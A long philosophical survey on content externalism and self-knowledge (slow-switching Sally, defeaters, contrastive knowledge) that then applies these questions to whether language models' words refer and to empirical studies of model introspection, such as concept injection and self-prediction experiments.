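A defeater is information that takes away a person's knowledge without making her belief false. Sawyer (2015), in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge and the McKinsey Paradox*, uses Dretske's example of a red wall. Someone can know that the wall is red by looking at it, without first checking the lighting. But coming to doubt the lighting can undermine her belief, even though the wall is red.

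Even a judgement that cannot be false can be defeated. Suppose someone uses a calculator to divide 1,009 by each of the eleven primes up to 31, finds that none of them goes in exactly, and concludes that 1,009 is prime. She knows that it is. Then she learns that her calculator often gets divisions wrong. Although 1,009 is necessarily prime and she has no evidence against it, she no longer knows that it is prime.

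So the guaranteed truth of Sally's judgement is not enough to protect it, and whether the news defeats it depends on what she is relying on. She may be aware, as Goldberg and Parent have each suggested, that judging what she is thinking makes the judgement true. If so, the news gives her no cause to doubt her reason, which is equally good on both planets. But a traveller who had never considered why such judgements are true might be so shaken by the news that she stopped trusting them, and she might then lose her knowledge until she had worked out why they can't go wrong.

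Crispin Wright's interpretation of Wittgenstein suggests another way that learning about the moves might undermine Sally's knowledge of her own thoughts. On this view, people's judgements about their own thoughts are warranted by default but lose that warrant once there is reasonable suspicion. Sally suspects that she can't identify the liquid she is thinking about, but she doesn't suspect that she is wrong to say she is thinking that water is wet. It isn't obvious that her suspicion about the liquid should count against that judgement.

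Larkin (2002), in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, would say that Sally can never be irrational in sticking to her judgement, because she could recognise evidence against it only by trusting the same introspection that produced it.

Larkin's argument doesn't cover the kind of reason for doubt found in the calculator case. The calculator's owner has no evidence against her conclusion, and none of her other beliefs conflicts with it, but she has an excellent reason to doubt it. If the news gives Sally a reason for doubt, it is a reason of this sort.

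This is a bigger problem for Larkin than for Burge, because Larkin thinks that unwitting travellers misreport thoughts that use their new concepts. If Sally heard about the moves and accepted Larkin's theory, she would have good reason to think that many of her past reports had been false and to wonder whether her present one was false too. It would be strange to call her doubt irrational. If Burge is right, she can safely stick to her judgement, but only because making the judgement makes it true.

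The news does defeat some of her other beliefs, including that she has been drinking the same liquid all her life. It also affects her reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* discusses the worry that self-verifying judgements give only "hollow" self-knowledge, because they don't help a thinker avoid simple logical errors. An informed traveller can avoid some of these errors by drawing no conclusion that depends on "water" having kept its meaning. But since she can't tell when it has, she must reject good arguments along with bad ones.

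### What she knows, and for what purpose

Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, thinks that accounts like Burge's establish less than compatibilists need. They show at best that a person can know by introspection that she is thinking that "water is wet", with the quotation marks essential to the claim. They don't yet show that she knows *what* she is thinking, the knowledge that slow switching threatens.

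Sally is like a man who wakes up in the boot of a moving car. He can be certain that he is *here*, but few people would say that he knows where he is. Similarly, Sally can be certain that she is thinking that water is wet without knowing what she is thinking in the sense that matters to Goldberg.

Parent's solution is to make knowing what one thinks depend on the purpose at hand, an idea he takes from Steven Boër and William Lycan's 1986 book on knowing who someone is. He thinks this solution helps even when the possibility of XYZ is relevant, as it is for Sally. He adds that a person can know that her thought is about water without knowing that water exists.

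Suppose one of the two liquids gives Sally a rash. A waiter asks what she is thinking of drinking, and she says "water". She knows what she is thinking of well enough for his purposes, since he only has to choose between the tap and the bottles behind the bar. Her doctor asks whether the water she keeps thinking about is the liquid that gives her the rash, and for the doctor's purposes she doesn't know. Likewise, the man in the boot knows where he is well enough to feel for the catch, but not well enough to direct the police.

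On this view, Goldberg's principle is right about the doctor's question but wrong about the waiter's, which may explain why it is so convincing in some examples but not in others. But the view leaves open which purpose philosophers have in mind when they ask whether externalism is compatible with self-knowledge. An incompatibilist will say that the question was always like the doctor's, and Parent's proposal can't show that she is wrong.

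### Water rather than gin

On Sawyer's contrastive view, knowledge relates a person to both a proposition and a set of alternatives, so that the person knows that *p* rather than that *q*. The usual view leaves out the alternatives, so that the person simply knows that *p*. The set usually includes only some of the ways in which *p* could be false. The idea comes from work on perception, where it fits the limits of what people and animals can tell apart. For instance, a ewe can smell the difference between her own lamb and the others in the field, but not between her lamb and an orphan that the farmer has wrapped in her lamb's hide.

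Sawyer (2014), in *Contrastive Self-Knowledge*, extends this to a boy who says that he hopes for a Nintendo DS for his birthday. He may know that he, rather than his cousin, hopes for one. But he may not know that he hopes for it rather than expects it, because he confuses hoping with expecting. He also may not know that he hopes for a DS rather than a DSi, because he has never learned the difference between the two consoles. The contrast is part of his knowledge, not part of his hope, which is simply for a DS. He need not be able to list the alternatives, because his abilities determine what they are.

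Sally's difficulty is like the boy's with the consoles. In the earlier example, she made 1,000 judgements, 600 of them on Earth. We can compare how she would answer two questions about those judgements before and after hearing the news.

| Question about her thought | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about water or gin? | Right 1,000 times | Right 1,000 times |
| Is it about the liquid you grew up with? | Always says yes, and is right 600 times | Says that she can't tell |

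So on Earth she knows that she is thinking that water is wet rather than that gin is wet, but she doesn't know that she is thinking that water is wet rather than that twater is wet. The same was true before she was told about the moves, which supports Brueckner's view that the news doesn't deprive her of any knowledge of her present thought.

The contrastive account also removes the oddity of saying that Sally knows she is thinking about water but not that she isn't thinking about twater. The sentence sounds absurd because it leaves out the contrasts. With them restored, it means that she can rule out gin but not twater. Sawyer can therefore keep the closure principle, which Dretske rejected. If Sally knew that she was thinking about water *rather than twater*, she could infer that she wasn't thinking about twater. But she knows only that she is thinking about water rather than gin, and nothing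 about twater follows from that.

Sawyer does not apply her account this way herself, however. She thinks that Burge and others have already answered the worry about how externalists can know their thoughts. She uses contrasts against the other main argument, that externalism would let people discover from the armchair that water exists. She considers the contrast between water and twater but rejects it. She argues that "twater" is a word for whatever look-alike kind our own concept does *not* pick out. Anyone who understands the story of Twin Earth can therefore know from the armchair that she isn't thinking about twater, just as she can know that she is here and not there. Sawyer instead contrasts our concept of water with the concept people would have on a "Dry Earth" where there was no such liquid and everyone hallucinated one.

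Sawyer's point works against a philosopher who has never left home and merely wonders whether her thoughts are about twater, but it helps Sally less. Sawyer assumes that "twater" stands for a concept the speaker lacks, but if Sally kept her old concept when she gained the new one, she has both. Besides, the man in the boot also knows that he is here and not there. Sally wants to know whether her thought is about the liquid on the planet where she was born, and learning that it is about this liquid and not the other one doesn't help her.

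If knowledge is contrastive, premise 2 of the discrimination argument is ambiguous. It may mean that someone who can't tell a water thought from a twater thought doesn't know that she is thinking about water *rather than twater*, which is true but not very worrying. Or it may mean that she doesn't know she is thinking about water rather than gin, which is false. Neither reading shows that she is in every sense ignorant of what she is thinking, so the argument fails as it stands.

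An incompatibilist can restate her case by insisting that knowing what one thinks, in the sense philosophers since Descartes have cared about, includes knowing that one is thinking that thought rather than any relevant twin thought. The dispute is then about which contrasts matter, and this is the old dispute about relevant alternatives in new words. Similarly, "water rather than twater" is mostly a new name for what Falvey and Owens called comparative knowledge.

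The contrastive account also gives Henry the same mixed result as Sally. He knows that he is looking at a barn rather than a tractor, but not that he is looking at a barn rather than a façade. The account therefore can't explain why Sally would be better off than Henry. To explain that, a compatibilist still has to say that Henry's belief could easily have been false and Sally's could not.

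## The language model retrained on a different use of a word

Philosophers imagine a traveller whose words change their reference without her noticing, and developers may be able to produce something similar by retraining a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. If developers train a model on British recipes and then retrain it on American ones, its word "chicory" may come to refer to a different salad plant. Could the model know, without looking anything up, which concept of chicory it was using?

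This question arises only if externalism applies to the model's words or internal states. The model must also have something like thoughts, and judgements about those thoughts, since the discrimination argument concerns knowledge. Philosophers disagree about both conditions. Nobody seems to have applied the argument to language models in print, so the verdicts below on the chicory model are inferences from the philosophical cases.

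### Whether a model's words refer to anything

If ants crossing sand happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", their pattern would not be about Peano. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) contrast the ants with Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. Although he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the one substantive thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel, his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

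A model might get its words in the same way. Sceptics object that it has learned only from strings of symbols, and that a word's form doesn't determine what the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings are words people used to talk about things, and that the words have this history whether or not the model has access to it. They think reference depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. They leave open whether it does, but note that chatbots interact with people in linguistically ordinary ways.

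They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brain. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept that he had joined the community and could refer to Peano. The example shows that contact through text can be enough for a thinker like Izzy, but not that a language model is a thinker.

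In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also apply the tradition of Kripke, Putnam and Burge to AI. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think that a model's words can refer, but that the usual versions of externalism are too centred on human beings to explain how.

David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that a "pure thinker" with no senses is possible. A pure thinker has no inputs or outputs, and Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are pure thinkers. A pure thinker would be hard to use in a Twin Earth story, because it would have had no contact with water, twater or anyone who had drunk either. A language model suits the story better, because people who had drunk one of the liquids wrote the text it learned from.

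*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) summarises the best-known case against reference, a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told in 2020. Two stranded people send each other messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and tries to impersonate one of the correspondents. It can't observe either island, so Bender and Koller think its replies have no connection with what the two people are discussing. An externalist can answer that the octopus, like Luke, got its words from people who were talking about real things.

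Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye concede more to externalism in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They accept that a speaker can refer to something without knowing its nature or how her word came to refer to it. But they think her intentions still matter, so a model that does not intend to use a word as others do cannot borrow its reference from them. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such requirement must be weak enough for young children to meet, and leave open whether a model could meet it.

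Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that such intentions are necessary. They imagine a doctor who means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" and sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although he did not intend to ask for a test. This shows that words can mean something the speaker did not have in mind. But the doctor did intend to write ordinary English to somebody, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that he had the right sort of intention and merely sent the message to the wrong person.

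The dispute affects which word the model is using. English has two words spelt "racket", one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić explain that David Kaplan thought the speaker's intention determines which of them she has used. If a model has no intentions, something else must determine whether its "chicory" is the British word or the American one, and its training text is an obvious candidate.

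Even if the model's words refer, it may not know anything. Stone and Stojnić expressly avoid crediting chatbots with minds. On their view, a chatbot's sentence "I am thinking about chicory" could be meaningful even if the chatbot had no thoughts. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that externalism does not explain what inside a model would let inherited reference guide its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports deep division over whether models understand language at all. To apply the discrimination argument, we have to assume that the chicory model has concepts and can make judgements about them.

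### Three ways to vary the chicory model

In Britain, "chicory" means the plant with pale, tightly packed leaves and "endive" means the curly one. American usage reverses the two words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pair as a real-life Twin Earth case, since someone who knows little about salad could use either word without knowing which plant it stood for.

Suppose developers train a model entirely on British text. This is a simplification, because most models learn from both British and American writing. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many linguistic communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate. They think the same is true of people, on a smaller scale. We can compare the British model with three others.

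- **The twin** has exactly the same weights, but its "chicory" stands for a different plant. It comes from a planet where people wrote the same text, character for character, about a look-alike plant.
- **The unreported change** is the British model after retraining on American recipes. It now uses "chicory" for the curly plant, but when a user asks what it means by the word, it still describes the pale one.
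- **The reported change** is also the result of retraining, but this model describes the curly plant when a user asks.

Only the twin forms a true Twin Earth pair with the British model, because retraining normally changes a model's weights, and what is written about chicory differs between American and British recipes. Boghossian's coin argument assumed that a coin had no features showing which mint had struck it, but a retrained model does have traces of its new training. Whether those traces affect its reports about itself depends on how the model works.

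Giving the British model American users would not by itself change its concept. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* argues similarly that an American's concept of chicory would not change just because she was in England. It might change if she talked about chicory a great deal there and no longer did so at home. The model's weights would stay the same however much it discussed chicory with Americans. Reynolds notes that changes in the world after training cannot affect the output of a model that relies on its training text alone. A traveller's concept can change as she drinks the local liquid, but a model with fixed weights needs retraining or new information from its users for its concept to change.

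### The tests applied to "I am using my concept of chicory"

Suppose the British model writes a salad recipe and adds, "I am using my concept of chicory." Its twin is internally identical, so if the twin is a relevant alternative, the model fails the evidence test.

The retrained models are harder to judge. Their weights differ from the British model's, so its internal states might rule them out, but this helps only if its report depends on the states that differ. When a model doesn't report the change, whatever produces its descriptions of itself seems unaffected by the new meaning.

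The tracking test is easier to pass. If the British model had been the twin, "chicory" would have stood for the look-alike plant in both its recipe and its report, so the report would still have been true. The same reasoning applies to retraining if the report uses the same concept as the recipe, but not if it describes the concept in other words.

| Model | "I am using my concept of chicory" | What it outputs when a user asks what "chicory" means |
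|---|---|---|
| British model | True | The pale plant, which is correct |
| Twin | True | The same description, correct of its own plant |
| Unreported change | True if the report reuses the recipe's concept | The pale plant, which is now wrong |
| Reported change | True if the report reuses the recipe's concept | The curly plant, which is correct |

A person's self-verifying judgement is guaranteed to use the right concept, but a model's report is not. One part of the network might determine how the model uses "chicory" in recipes, and another how it uses the word in reports about itself. If retraining changed only the first part, the model might falsely report that a recipe used the old concept when it used the new one. This is the mistake that Larkin attributed to Bob, and it is more plausible in a model than in a person.

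Someone who thinks that only a word's public history determines its reference might object that "chicory" refers to the same plant everywhere in the model's output. The report would then be true but uninformative, because it would be true even if the way the model wrote recipes had no influence on the report.

### Descriptions that lag behind

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. If they later changed its design but not this answer, it would keep giving the old description.

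We can compare this with an experiment in which the question contains the word the model has to describe. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers representing each new word. For instance, the model learned to answer in one sentence when a user asked for that kind of answer with one of the words. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant, although they had never trained it on descriptions of them.

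The researchers checked each description by putting it in the request in place of the invented word and measuring whether the model behaved in the same way. Across seven words, the words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92 per cent of the way from its usual level to the level in the training examples, and the descriptions moved it 83 per cent. But the model can use a word reliably and still describe it badly. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the figures were 103 per cent for the word and 32 per cent for its description.

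When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, so the synonym was fairly good as a prediction of the model's behaviour. It matters to an externalist that the synonym was still false as a claim about English, because English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief".

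Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model's reports can lag behind its behaviour during training. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care more about the noise of a washing machine than about its price. They generated the preferences at random so that the model could not guess them from common sense. They trained the model only on choices, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it had weighed each feature.

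After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, where 1 would be a perfect match, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. For a while, the model had learned to choose in a new way but could not accurately describe how.

This delay does not always occur. In a single run, when the researchers let the model reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Two models from Google's Gemma-4 family also showed no delay, though only the larger one gave accurate reports. The smaller Qwen3 models never caught up when the researchers trained all their layers.

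Atkinson and colleagues also looked for something like the reuse of a concept. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair gave accurate reports. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports, against 0.08 in the others. Layer 38 mattered most for both tasks in the models with accurate reports, while the choices of the other models depended most on layer 49.

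This supports the idea that reports change with behaviour when both depend on the same internal states. The evidence applies only to groups of models, not to individual ones, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Some models gave accurate reports despite a low score, and the researchers suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", reaching the right answer by some unrelated route, like the man who read entrails and correctly concluded that he had a brain. Another limitation is that the experiment was about preferences, not about what a word refers to.

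If the results carry over to "chicory", the model's description of how it uses the word is most likely to lag behind its actual use when the American text contains plenty of recipes but no definitions, since the model would then learn the new use without any training on how to describe it. The description could also change before the use does, if developers added a document announcing that the model now uses American English but gave it no American recipes.

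Training a model to describe itself does not reliably solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models could learn to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a feature of one response more easily than a general tendency. The computation that produces the response represents the feature, but no single computation represents how the model behaves across many situations. Burge's self-verifying judgements are similarly limited to single occasions. "I am using my concept of chicory" is such a judgement, but "I use 'chicory' for the pale plant" describes a habit that retraining can change.

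An outdated description can still come from a process with a good record. Suppose the British model describes 1,000 food words correctly, and retraining then changes its use of 40 of them without changing any descriptions. It still describes 960 of them, or 96 per cent, correctly. A process reliabilist who counts all 1,000 together might call the description of "chicory" justified, although it is false. But the process isn't locally reliable for any of the 40 words whose use has changed, and these are the words a user would most need to ask about.

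### Whether retraining makes the variants relevant

The alternative that is hardest for a model to detect is also the most far-fetched. The British model's twin is exactly like it inside, but requires a planet where people wrote the same words about a different plant. Warfield's reply therefore works as well for the British model as for Oscar. Retrained models exist, but their weights differ from the original's. The unreported change causes the most trouble because it could easily happen and would not show up in the model's description of itself.

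Retraining is common. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 retrained models from a single public website. But a model retrained to answer customers' questions about parcels probably means the same by "chicory" as before. Even if widespread switching makes switched concepts relevant in general, it doesn't follow that every kind of retraining makes them relevant for every word.

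The alternative becomes much more realistic if a company offers British and American versions of its model and sends each question to one of them. A user could then easily have got her answer from the other version. It doesn't matter whether the two versions count as the same model, just as it doesn't matter that Judy could not have been Trudy.

Retraining may be a bigger problem for internalists than for externalists. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* argues that internalists must accept more unnoticed changes of concept, because they typically say that Burge's patient acquires a new concept of arthritis when he accepts his doctor's correction. The patient, however, thinks he has only corrected a false belief. Similarly, if a model's concept of chicory depended only on its weights, learning that chicory is good with walnuts might change the concept. An externalist can say the model has learned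 something new about the same plant.

A model that could compare itself with its earlier version might detect a change that its ordinary reports missed. Yoshida and colleagues trained an add-on that uses this kind of comparison to detect changes in how readily models comply with harmful requests. The add-on receives what the original weights compute and what the retraining contributes as separate inputs. With it, a retrained model can describe how its behaviour has shifted. The add-on also worked on models and categories of harm that were not used in its training.

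This resembles the comparative knowledge that Slow-Switching Sally lacks, but the add-on learned to make its comparisons from the researchers' measurements of behaviour. Doing the same for "chicory" would require measuring how models use the word before and after retraining. Even a perfect comparison of weights could not distinguish the British model from its twin, because their weights are the same.

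Suppose a user tells the British model that it may have been retrained on American text. As with Sally, the news gives it no reason to doubt "I am using my concept of chicory", provided that this report reuses the concept. But the news undermines a description the model learned earlier, which retraining could have made false. The model could look for evidence in its recent recipes or, with web access, search for current American usage. Anything it learned this way would come from investigation, so it would not be armchair knowledge.

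The news might also change the concept. Telling Sally that she may be on Twin Earth doesn't make her think about twater. But if a model has learned both uses of "chicory", a message saying that it now uses American English could lead it to write about the curly plant for the rest of the conversation, even if the message was false when the user sent it.

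## The model with a concept inserted into its processing

A reliabilist who wants to argue that a language model has self-knowledge has to show that the model's reports about itself depend on the states they describe. Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in a person, because they can change one of the model's internal states and see whether its report changes too.

Experiments of this kind can test whether a model detects that something has altered its state, whether it can name what the state is now about, or whether it can compare the state with an earlier one. A model could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Similarly, a man who wakes in the night may know that he heard a noise without knowing what it was, or recognise it as the boiler without knowing whether the boiler sounded like that last winter.

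### Adding a pattern for bread

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic describes a method called concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded the activations at one layer just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words, which left roughly what was specific to bread.

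Lindsey could then add this pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation. If *h* is what the layer would normally compute and *v* is the pattern for bread, the model continues with *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

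A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and did not mention the concept before claiming to detect it. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect one.

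Suppose there were 1,000 trials at these rates, 500 of them with an injection. Opus 4.1 would detect and name the concept in about 100 of those 500, and would give no false alarms in the other 500. If it answered "no" in the 400 trials where it failed, all of its "yes" answers would be right, but only 500 of its 900 "no" answers, or 56 per cent, would be. (In reality, some of the failures were garbled or confused.) A process reliabilist could therefore call the model's claims to detect a thought reliable and its denials unreliable. If she assessed all the answers together, she would find that 60 per cent were right.

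The results depended heavily on where and how strongly Lindsey injected the concept. Opus 4.1 did best when he used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. With later layers, it sometimes reported the thought only after the word had appeared in its answer. Weak injections often had no visible effect, while very strong ones took over the answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model reported seeing a speck of dust. In another trial, an injection of "ocean" led to the answer "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

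Claude Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, but among the other models, success did not closely follow general ability. Models given only the initial training on text gave so many false alarms that they showed no net ability to detect injections. Versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also gave many false alarms in some cases. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

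Lindsey also checked whether an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

### What makes a report introspective

Two of the four criteria Lindsey proposes for introspective awareness are that the report be accurate and that it be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. Grounding is close to the tracking test that Falvey and Owens applied to Sally, except that it concerns a change inside the model. Researchers can test for grounding by injecting a concept, because they make the change themselves.

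The internality criterion requires the state to influence the report through the model's internal processing, not through what the model has already written. A model that keeps writing about bread might infer the inserted concept after a few sentences by reading its own answer, but any other reader could do the same. Lindsey therefore counted a trial only if the model claimed to detect the thought before mentioning the word.

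Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a definition without this requirement. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its writing process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which was impossible. Comșa and Shanahan think the description merely imitated what human writers say about their work, so they do not count it as introspection.

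They do count a report about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, as introspection. With the setting low, another Gemini model correctly estimated that it was low, inferring this from its recent answers, which had been consistent and focused. The setting had made the answers that way, so it was causally connected to the report. But the model learned about itself from its own behaviour, as Ryle thought people do, and its report fails Lindsey's criterion of internality. Lindsey prefers a definition on which introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

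The last criterion is metacognitive representation. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it produce the word "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, then add "love" because the stimulation makes that word likely. The report would be accurate and depend on the state, but Lindsey thinks that to meet this criterion the model must also register that it is having a thought about love before it finishes the sentence.

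This criterion is stricter than Gibbons's account of self-knowledge, on which it may be enough for a thought to supply the content of the report. A model could also fail the criterion for a reason that has little to do with the discrimination argument, which concerns only what Sally is thinking. Lindsey's question about injected thoughts indirectly tests the criterion, since a tendency to say "bread" would not by itself lead a model to say it had detected an injection. Lindsey says he has not shown directly that models meet the criterion.

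A report can also be grounded but false. In another experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect.

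This experiment is about naming an earlier state, a bit like Boghossian's example of knowing what one thought a moment ago. It suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its processing before the word appeared. But the model had not chosen the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it.

### The apple problem

To succeed in Lindsey's main experiment, a model had to both detect an injected thought and name it. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the models often detected an injection without being able to name it.

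At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported detecting a thought in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers. Its highest rate of naming the right concept at any layer was 13.9 per cent. Llama did best at both tasks when the injection was at layer 30, where it detected 31.7 per cent of the injections and correctly named the concept in 12.9 per cent. It therefore named the right concept for only about two fifths of the injections it detected. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

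Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (75 per cent) were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald found that the models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the injected concept was, whereas we would expect wrong guesses to be related to the concept if the models had partly recognised it. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

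Other results support this distinction:

- When the researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection rose by at most 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected about as many injections as before. At later layers, though, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- Qwen took longer to produce right answers than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, the correct word appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for a wrong guess.

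A natural explanation is that the model notices a disturbance and starts to guess, and the continuing injection sometimes pushes the right word into its answer. If so, even a correct name may be closer to the answer "love" than to the recognition Lindsey wanted.

The "apple" answers also show why a reliabilist needs more than a causal connection between a state and a report. Injecting "water" may cause a model to report a thought about apples, and so may injecting "dust". The state triggers the report without supplying its content. These models often seem to make the kind of mistake Larkin attributed to Bob.

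It is also unclear how much of the detection is genuine. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on settings where this did not happen. Even in one of these settings, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than this, so the effect remains, but these controls make it look less impressive.

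A small model may not be able to detect injected thoughts at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers about injected thoughts with its answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections made "yes" more likely on both kinds of question, and this general shift fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect them. The paper allows that larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem.

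Training can improve a model's ability both to detect an inserted concept and to name it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and correctly named 71.2 per cent of concepts that were not in their training, without false alarms. This suggests that the poor results of untrained models are not a fixed limit. A process reliabilist could accept the trained model's reports as justified, even though the ability came from training.

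*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed a model's activations only while it was processing earlier text, so the injection had ended before the model began to answer. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the model still carried information that distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. They point out that this information might influence the model's answer without the model recognising it as a trace of its own earlier state.

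### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested how well models could predict their own behaviour. They trained each model to answer questions about itself, such as what the second character of its answer to a given request would be. They also trained a second model on the first model's actual behaviour. If the first model's predictions relied only on facts that both had learned in training, the second should have done just as well.

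Llama 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5 per cent of the time, while another model trained to predict Llama was correct 31.8 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4 and 36.6 per cent. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had some access to facts about themselves that did not come from their training data. They did not find this advantage in self-prediction on more complex tasks.

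They then took a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further, which changed that behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so the predictions had at least partly changed with it. But a model could predict how it behaves now without comparing that with its old behaviour, or even knowing that it used to behave differently, just as Sally can report her present thought without knowing that her concept has changed.

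Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that another model may be worse at predicting Llama simply because it is very different from Llama. A nearly identical model would be a fairer comparison. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence a model found more probable:

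Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

Song and colleagues also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If a model has special access to its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model. They found no such advantage once they accounted for the similarity between models. They got the same result when they asked models which of two words better continued a text.

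The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, Song and colleagues did not, and the tasks differed. Song and colleagues also allow that larger, closed models might do better. Lindsey thinks that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can use their own learned abstractions, but that this does not show any awareness of what is going on inside them.

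Both studies asked a model to report its tendencies, rather than to detect an altered state or say what a current thought was about. Such reports are closer to "I use 'chicory' for the pale plant" than to "I am using my concept of chicory".

A reliabilist may not be troubled that a near-identical model could do as well. Michaelian accepts that someone else might know a person's thoughts as well as she does. The bigger problem for him is that the correlation between a model's answers about grammar and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. All the models did better than chance at identifying the grammatical sentence, but their answers were a poor guide to the preferences they showed in producing text.

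### Reporting what training has changed

Retraining alters a model more thoroughly than an injection does, and the effects last. Lindsey recounts an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. They described their current behavior correctly, but doing so does not require comparing it with their past behavior. Song and colleagues also suggest that such descriptions might come from associations in the original training text. If people who write about dangerous code often call it dangerous, a model trained to produce such code may also pick up the description.

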